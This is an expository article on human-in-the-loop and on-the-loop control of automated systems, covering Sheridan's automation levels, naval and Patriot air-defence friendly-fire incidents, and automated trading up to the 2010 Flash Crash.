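# Humans in the loop and on the loop: the gradual shift of control to AI systems in armed forces and companies

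## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

A person is in the loop if an automated system needs that person's approval before each action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches, and the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. A person is out of the loop (some authors write "off the loop") if the system acts and nobody can step in while it does so.

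Armed forces use these terms for missile defences, drones and targeting software. Companies use them for trading systems, insurance claims and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a payment system. In both, the human role has tended to shrink from approving actions to watching them, mostly through small steps such as upgrading a component, raising a limit or giving one supervisor a second system to oversee. Specialists disagree about how well people can do either job and whether anyone can stop this shift.

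### From approval to veto

A company might use software to read suppliers' invoices and prepare the payments. If the software requires approval, a clerk must press a button for each payment. If she has a veto instead, every payment leaves at five o'clock unless she blocks it. She sees the same list on the same screen under both settings, and on most days the same payments go out. But if she is ill for a day, the approval setting leaves suppliers waiting and complaining, while the veto setting lets every payment go out, including one for a forged invoice.

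The change also means the company can learn less afterwards. When she had to approve each invoice, the company had a record that she pressed the button. If she now lets an invoice through without vetoing it, there is no such record, and her manager cannot tell whether she read it and agreed or never opened it.

Requiring approval can do more harm than letting software act unless someone stops it. If software detects stolen payment cards but a clerk must approve each freeze, a thief can keep spending while the clerk is at lunch. The safer default depends on whether a wrong action or a missing one would do more harm, and on whether anyone can undo the harm.

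### Where the words come from

In the debate about weapons, the usual definitions come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only at a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both while an operator supervises it and can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. The US weapons directive of the same year calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

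The terms predate Human Rights Watch's report. It quotes the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring "the execution of certain decisions".

"In the loop" is decades older and comes from engineering. A control loop is a cycle in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a goal, and a motor or valve makes the correction. A thermostat runs this cycle without a person, while a driver who watches the speedometer and eases off the pedal is part of one. In a report for NASA, *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, Pedelty (1965) sorted control systems by whether they had a human in the loop and described how engineers remove the human. They start with a working system that a person controls, find out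 what the person does, and build machinery that does the same. They remove the person if the machinery works well enough, and otherwise keep the person with less to do.

A person who stays with less to do is doing what researchers came to call supervisory control. The person gives the machine instructions, the machine carries them out by itself for a short period and under restricted conditions, and the person watches and takes over or reprograms it when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied this arrangement in undersea vehicles that people steer from a distance, and drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. Their original table runs to three pages. Later authors usually print a short version of it:

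| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
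| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

At level 5 the person is in the loop, and at level 6 on the loop. From level 7 upwards the person is out of the loop for that action, though at level 7 there may still be time to prevent the next one. Only the step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens if the person does nothing, although it looks no bigger than any other step on the scale.

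### Which loop?

A single scale treats a job as one thing, and most jobs have parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry robot that the country installed along its border with the North for testing in 2010, shows how far apart the functions can lie. According to Human Rights Watch, the robot detects people with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command centre, where soldiers talk to the person and decide whether to fire. Detection is automatic and firing is not. (An engineering journal reported that the robot also has an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision itself.)

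The payment clerk is in the loop for only the last of these four functions, because she approves every payment. The software reads the invoice, compares it with the order and recommends payment. If it misreads the account number, her screen shows the wrong number with no sign of the error. Unless she opens the original invoice, her approval depends on the three functions the software performed.

The statement that a system has a human in the loop is incomplete unless it specifies which loop. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card produced with Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates how to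 hit it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but nobody is in it if the loop is the guidance after launch. The card adds that the degree of human involvement can change during an operation, which a fixed label does not show.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop of driving the car, because they switch the system on, steer, and can switch it off. For the narrower task of holding speed and distance, the driver only monitors and is therefore on the loop. DiNapoli concludes that the Defense Department should give up the term. A less drastic remedy is to specify each time which action is meant and what happens to it if the person does not respond.

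### Two conditions for real control

Even when the loop is specified, the label describes a person's formal role, which may not match their control in practice. In 2012, Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor had so little influence that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. It gave no numerical threshold for that influence. Two simple arithmetic conditions help to draw the line.

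A person can stop a system's action only if the time to override exceeds the response time. The time to override runs from when a person could first see what the system is about to do until nobody can stop it. The response time is what the person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. Suppose payment software holds each payment for ten minutes and then sends it irreversibly. A clerk checks the list every fifteen minutes and needs three minutes to read a doubtful invoice, decide and block the payment. She can stop a forgery only if it arrives within the seven minutes before her next check. If forgeries arrive at random moments, she can stop an average of 7 in 15, a little under half, although the company's procedures describe her as supervising all of them. A bell that rang at each doubtful invoice would remove most of the delay in noticing and bring her response time close to three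 minutes, well within the ten.

Some weapons act too fast for an alarm to help. The military analyst Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, says an operator has half a second to override C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. In that time the operator can only react by reflex, without making a judgement.

A person in the loop faces a different kind of time limit. The system waits for approval, but the chance to act may pass. The operator of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, must give the command to fire almost at once or the interceptor will arrive too late. The operator is therefore under much the same pressure to approve before thinking.

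The other condition concerns quantity. The number of decisions multiplied by the time to check each one must fit into the supervisors' working time:

decisions per hour × seconds per check ≤ number of supervisors × 3,600

If a system produces 100 decisions an hour and each takes 60 seconds to check, one supervisor can check only 60 of them. If she is on the loop, the other 40 go ahead unchecked. If she is in the loop, they wait for her approval, and by the end of an eight-hour day 320 are waiting, so she will be under pressure to approve decisions without reading them.

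Now an upgrade doubles the flow to 200 decisions an hour. If the supervisor still spends 60 seconds on each decision she checks, she checks 60 an hour and 140 pass unchecked. Her coverage has fallen from 60 per cent to 30, although she works as hard as before. If she looks at every decision, she has 18 seconds for each. Checking every decision for 60 seconds would take 12,000 seconds an hour, which requires four supervisors, up from two before the upgrade.

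She could check only a sample, as auditors do, but a random sample would catch errors in proportion to its size. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, the doubled flow contains two errors an hour, and a random 30 per cent sample catches 0.6 of them on average, assuming she spots every error in it. The software could instead pick out the 60 most doubtful cases for her. That may work far better, but she would not see wrong decisions to which the software had assigned high confidence.

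Both conditions are necessary, but neither is enough on its own. A supervisor with plenty of time may still lack the information to spot an error, or may trust the machine despite evidence that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### Three routes by which the human role shrinks

Some organisations openly move people from approving decisions to overseeing them. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that the forces had to move from a "human in the loop" to a "human on the loop" to make decisions "at the speed of relevance"; DiNapoli reprints the exchange. In its roadmap for unmanned systems from 2011 to 2036, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the US Defense Department wrote of "gradually reducing the degree of human control". The department also promised that people would keep control over the use of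 force for the foreseeable future.

The human role can also shrink without anyone planning or deciding it, while the procedures still describe the same person with the same duties.

A faster or more capable component is enough to reduce a person's control. Pedelty expected in 1965 that aircraft autopilots could take over more of the pilot's duties as better sensors became available. In DiNapoli's account of cruise control, the 1992 version only warned the driver of an object ahead, while later versions brake by themselves. Speed matters as much as capability. Air Force planners wrote in 2009, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that drones able to perceive and act with little human input "will greatly shorten decision time". People still need as long to notice and understand what is happening, so they have less time to intervene. The payment clerk can lose her veto in this way through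 a change outside her company. If the bank replaces overnight transfers with instant ones, she no longer has until midnight to recall a payment, even though nobody at the bank or in her office was thinking about supervision.

Delegated authority is the set of actions that a system may take without human approval. It can be limited by type of task or target, place, duration, amount of money or force, and the mode in which the system runs. Suppose the clerk approves only payments above €1,000, which make up 30 in 100 invoices. After a year without trouble, the company raises the limit to €10,000, leaving her 5 in 100. She is still in the loop, but only for a sixth of the invoices she used to see. The year without trouble was a reasonable but weak ground for the change, because it tested the software on small invoices and a forger has more to gain from large ones. In a weapon, authority can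 widen through an exception. The US Air Force is developing unmanned aircraft that fly beside a fighter and take direction from its pilot. DiNapoli asks whether the pilot is still in the loop, and in what sense, if one of them briefly leaves its assigned task to deal with a threat to the fighter. Permission to do so would be easy to defend, but it would also let the aircraft act in a fight without the pilot's direction.

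Organizations may also give each supervisor more decisions to handle, usually to save money. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described many operators' work as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". To a manager, such a job looks like spare capacity. Pedelty had counted it as a benefit that a person relieved of tedium by the machine can divide attention between several tasks. The Air Force's 2009 plan applied this idea to flying, and one pilot might control several drones at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics*.

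Whether a pilot can supervise several drones depends on when they announce their attacks, because she can judge only one attack at a time. Suppose that each drone announces an attack and carries it out after 150 seconds unless she stops it, and that she needs 60 seconds to judge each attack. If two drones announce attacks at the same moment, she can judge both within 120 seconds. If four do, she would finish judging the third only after 180 seconds, and by then the third and fourth drones have attacked. She is then out of the loop for half of her drones, although neither her orders nor the way the drones work has changed.

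## Air and missile defence, from the 1970s to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Navies were among the first to put people on the loop of a weapon, because anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to approve each shot. In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-built Styx missiles, killing 47 of her crew. Engineers in several countries later built anti-ship missiles that fly a few metres above the waves, where a ship's radar cannot detect them until they are close.

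### How much warning a ship gets

Radar waves travel in a nearly straight line, and the sea curves away beneath them. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2Rh). Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers do the sum with a radius a third larger than the earth's, about 8,500 km. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the formula shortens to 4.12√h. A missile above the surface has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up:

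distance at first sight ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 16 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or a little under 26 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 86 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 29.

The crew cannot use all of that time to decide, because their own missile needs time to reach the attacker. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, the officers take 15 seconds to decide, and the ship's missile averages 600 metres per second. After 25 seconds the fast attacker is 3.2 km away. The two missiles meet 1.3 km from the ship, and if the defender misses, the attacker hits the ship a second and a half later. Doubling the radar's height to 32 m adds less than 8 seconds against the same missile.

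### Phalanx and Aegis

The US Navy brought the Phalanx into service in 1980 as a last defence against missiles that had got past a ship's other defences. It is a six-barrelled gun mounted together with its own radars and computer, and its effective range is about 1.5 km. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second covers it in less than two.

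In automatic mode the gun fires without an order from an operator. Its search radar sweeps the surroundings, and the computer discards objects whose speed or course does not fit an attack on the ship. The tracking radar locks on to what remains, and the gun fires. The radar then follows both the missile and the stream of bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim to close the gap between them. Once the missile breaks up, the gun stops firing and turns to the next target. In manual mode the system carries out the same steps but opens fire only when an operator orders it to.

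The Phalanx cannot tell friend from foe, so the captain has to know who is nearby before allowing it to fire by itself. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* locked on to chaff, radar-reflecting material that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released to decoy a missile, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. But keeping the automatic mode off is also risky. When an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, the ship's Phalanx was on standby. Both missiles hit the ship, and 37 sailors died.

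Aegis, which the US Navy introduced in 1983, connects a cruiser's or destroyer's radar, computers and missiles, and lets the captain choose how much of an engagement to automate. In the Manual setting, people direct each engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any threat that fits the captain's criteria unless a person stops it. The criteria can include speed, height, distance, direction and the reply to an identification signal. A captain can therefore stay in the loop for aircraft but delegate the decision to fire on fast, low missiles from one direction, staying on the loop for those. Crews also have a physical switch that cuts the connection between the computer and the launchers.

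The case for the automatic setting is strong when many missiles arrive at once but weaker when the object on the screen might be an airliner. US weapons policy has since made an exemption for supervised defences of this kind.

### A captain who fired and an officer who did not report an attack

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

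A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The aircraft had climbed steadily along its assigned airway and transmitted a civilian code. Crew members had told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up, and one had reported a military code. The investigators thought that this operator had left his equipment set to the area of the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. They attributed much of the remaining error to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew fitted the data to the attack they expected.

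Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He was in the loop, and Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout, but its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen.

In Stanislav Petrov's case the machine was wrong. Paul Scharre opens *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, with an alarm in a Soviet bunker just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down an airliner with 269 people aboard, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Oko, a new satellite system for detecting launches, indicated that the United States had fired one missile and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.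 He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had misled the satellites.

The *Vincennes* and Petrov incidents are weaker evidence than the people who cite them suggest. People who want more automation cite the *Vincennes*, and those who want a human decision cite Petrov. An automatic Aegis might still have shot down Flight 655, because it would have applied whatever criteria a captain had set in the middle of a gunfight. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons. His role in the loop was to pass on warnings, and officers above him might also have doubted this one. Two famous incidents also cannot show how often people or machines err.

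The two cases differ in what they required of people. Petrov drew on his sense of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which no sensor in the system measured. The *Vincennes* crew had to read numbers correctly under fire, which computers do better. A person in the loop is likely to add most if they know something relevant that the system does not take into account, and have enough time and quiet to use it. In 2003, American crews operating the Patriot missile system had little of either.

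### How Patriot became an automatic system

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, the US Army first developed the concept of Patriot in 1961 as a defence against aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system the Army fielded in January 1984 had two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator had to authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fired unless an operator halted it, and operators had few opportunities to influence what it did before it fired.

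An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, in air full of friendly, hostile and ambiguous objects. The Army therefore initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode, which stayed in the system for Cold War emergencies.

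From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. These arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Scientists have disputed how many Scuds the crews hit, but the Army was pleased, and Hawley writes that its satisfaction turned into unwarranted reliance on the automatic mode. He had read the research on people and automation and wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but it had no effect. After the war the Army also shortened crews' training and assigned less experienced people to the system.

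In an earlier review for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) found that the crews' role had changed "by degrees" over 25 years as engineers added automation to cope with new threats, and found no single decision to put crews on the loop. In studies of how operators used the system, assessors kept checking controls, displays and symbols as if operators still ran the engagement by hand. When tests exposed human errors, officials tended to classify them as training problems and leave them unfixed.

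### Three incidents in twelve days

The United States and its allies took about 60 Patriot batteries to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

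On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

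The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its lack of an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about nearby air traffic.

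The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It said that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley gives less than ten seconds for the same engagement. He may have counted from a different moment, but the board's figure deserves more weight because it had witness statements and data from the aircraft's recorder. One minute was long enough to ask a neighbouring unit whether a friendly aircraft was returning, but the crew had learned in training to fire early and trust the system.

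US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification, and its investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", as DVIDS reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

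**The F-16, 24 March.** Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Nobody was hurt. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board's summary, which does not give the time he had. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot had done the right thing. Coyle also expected investigators to examine the automatic mode, in which a radar can lock on without any action by the crew. So the pilot may have been responding to a machine's mistake when he made his own, and only luck kept the soldiers at the battery alive.

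**The F/A-18, 2 April.** After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This workaround in effect put a person back in the loop, because no launcher could fire until somebody made it ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The operators grew "increasingly confident" as their reports matched, according to a Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). U.S. forces then fired two missiles, killing the pilot of one jet, Lieutenant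 Nathan White.

Hawley traces the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If each crew had judged independently, with a one-in-ten chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile, all three would be wrong together only once in a thousand cases, and their matching reports would have been good evidence. If the same interference misled all their equipment, the chance that all three were wrong could be almost one in ten.

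The accounts differ on who fired. According to Central Command, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director there only said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and in flight the missile's own seeker found White's aircraft.

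If Hawley is right, the workaround had combined two decisions in one switch, so the director's order removed the need for approval when he thought he was only preparing to approve a shot. The crew still had a veto because they could have destroyed the missile in flight, and an Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not destroying it. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair and doubts that the crew knew what they had shot at. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

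### Why a very accurate system was wrong so often

Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. But two of the eleven engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

Part of the explanation is that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in thirty days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Suppose the software recognises every real missile but mistakes an aircraft for a missile on one flight in 20,000. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew who trusted it would be right about almost every aircraft, yet roughly one in every five or six missile symbols would be a friendly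 aircraft. The board called the automatic protocol a poor match for these conditions. It would have suited a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the area.

### What the crews had learned to do

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at this. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley came to think that alertness was only part of the problem.

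Crews practised fixed drills, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and passed if they completed the steps. The drills rarely included cases in which crews should have doubted the screen. Earlier tests had shown that the software confused aircraft with missiles, but the training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key crew positions and reassigned them before they became proficient.

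For two decades Patriot had been required to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that, in practice, officials treated the requirement as met if somebody sat at the console. He concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, whatever its mode. He argues that crews must learn from experience when the machine is fallible and train on hard and surprising cases, and that developers must test the people and the machine together early enough to change the design. Such early testing is the hardest of these to achieve, because the Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements at the start and runs realistic tests when little money or time is left for changes.

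Hawley had warned the Army eleven years before, so he has a stake in this reading, and it is easier to see a pattern after an accident. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both criticised the same habit of trusting the software. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. He argues that operators who insist on checking everything would be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles, and he regards too little trust as a fault as well. But he doubts that anyone can reliably supervise such a system, even after good training.

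### What changed after 2003

The first response was to take authority away from the crews. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request permission, so the rule more or less took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately for the troops it protected, no more ballistic missiles came. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot firing in 2017.

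The Army wanted crews back in the loop. A July 2003 briefing recommended manual operation, safe areas for friendly aircraft, and an end to batteries working on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, better links between air defences, and repairs to the encrypted identification system, which was known to fail in exercises. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an identification check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

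Later software and a new coordination centre at battalion level gave Patriot crews more information and oversight, and instructors taught them to question the system's classifications. But in tests of the new software in 2006, Hawley's team far too often saw shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them. The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. Hawley reported in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training was not much longer than before.

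With Patriot, armed forces reversed a shift towards automation within weeks, but only after three people had died. They gave up little protection by doing so, because the enemy had stopped firing the missiles that had justified the automatic mode. Developing operators' skill at making firing decisions took much longer than restoring their authority to make them.

### How newer defences divide the task

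Defences on land have the least time to react. Active protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, which the Israeli and US armies have fitted to tanks, detect an incoming rocket by radar, calculate whether it will hit the vehicle and, if so, fire a burst of metal at it. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 250 metres per second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds, and a person needs about half that time just to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. The tank's crew decide whether to switch the system on, but they are out of the loop for each shot.

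*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways to control a weapon: limits on what it may do, limits on where people use it, and supervision while it runs. Trophy is controlled in the first two ways. It acts only against projectiles on course for its own vehicle, and commanders have to keep their infantry clear of the blast. These limits work because few other things look like a grenade in flight. Patriot also had limits on its targets, but a descending Tornado fell within them.

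Iron Dome, in service since 2011, automates much of the judgement that comes before its operator's hurried command to fire. Its radar tracks a rocket, and its software predicts where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the system does not fire an interceptor. The operator is in the loop for firing, but in practice the software determines which rockets to leave alone.

Ships still combine the two arrangements. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, that had come within about a mile. Fortune (2024) reported that attacks in the Red Sea had given sailors "just seconds" to decide. That December the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 on a refuelling flight after the jet was mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile. Both aviators survived. The ship also fired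 at another jet and narrowly missed.

Better sensors and a human decision-maker did not keep the *Gettysburg* from shooting down the wrong aircraft, as the *Vincennes* had in 1988. The *Gettysburg* had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service, far better connected than that of the *Vincennes*, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission*. Investigators called her captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* recounts that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, and that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Navy also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet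 Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. The cause was still under investigation when the Associated Press published *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026), so the incident is not yet evidence for or against automation.

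The US Army's rules for engaging a target now depend on how much time crews have to respond. Crews may respond rapidly to ballistic missiles, but different rules apply to slower aircraft and cruise missiles. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* argues that those rules will also have to allow faster responses, and predicts that AI tools will make this possible by distinguishing threats more reliably. The change would give crews more authority to fire quickly at aircraft, which Patriot systems twice misidentified as missiles in 2003.

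## Automated trading and its emergency stops

Trading firms were among the first companies to let machines make decisions faster than people could follow. They were competing on speed, because the first buyer to reach a good price usually gets it. The firms kept staff at screens who could switch the software off. After two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, regulators came to rely less on those people and more on automatic limits that people set in advance.

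### From program trading to execution algorithms

In the 1980s "program trading" meant sending an exchange orders for a whole basket of shares at once, usually by computer. One popular use was portfolio insurance, in which a formula set how many stock-index futures a fund should sell as the market fell. The value of these futures follows an index such as the S&P 500, so selling them helps offset losses on the fund's shares. People generally placed the orders, and brokers on a trading floor carried them out. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent. Portfolio insurers sold because prices were falling, and their selling pushed prices down further, although economists still disagree about how much of the crash this explains. A presidential task force recommended circuit breakers, rules that halt trading once prices have moved by a set amount, and US exchanges introduced them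 in 1988.

Over the next two decades computers replaced the trading floors and most of the remaining human steps. An investor with a large holding to sell can now give the whole order to an execution algorithm, which splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sets the price, size and timing of each. The investor is in the loop for the parent order, but staff are at best on the loop for the child orders, because they can only watch trades appear on a screen and switch the algorithm off. High-frequency traders delegated even more to their programs, which choose what to trade as well as how, and may hold a position for less than a second.

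### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the Flash Crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. By 2:30 that afternoon, worries about Greek debt had pushed the Dow down by about 2.5 per cent. Waiting buy orders for the E-Mini, the most active future on the S&P 500, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

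At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article reprinted with the official summary in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company's algorithm targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

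In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May a person again approved the sale, but the algorithm took only volume into account, and the company sold the same number of contracts in about 20 minutes.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose 20,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves and volume rises to 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though nobody new wants to keep them.

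High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts the fund sold and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

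The last drop in the E-Mini was too fast for any human to respond. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. The operator of a C-RAM gun has about as long to override it. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

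Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, so the pause probably helped by letting buy orders build up. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while prices were rising fast, which suggests that the shortage of buyers did more harm than the sale alone. We can't know what would have happened without the pause, but in a slide presented later that month, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff also dated the start of the rebound to it.

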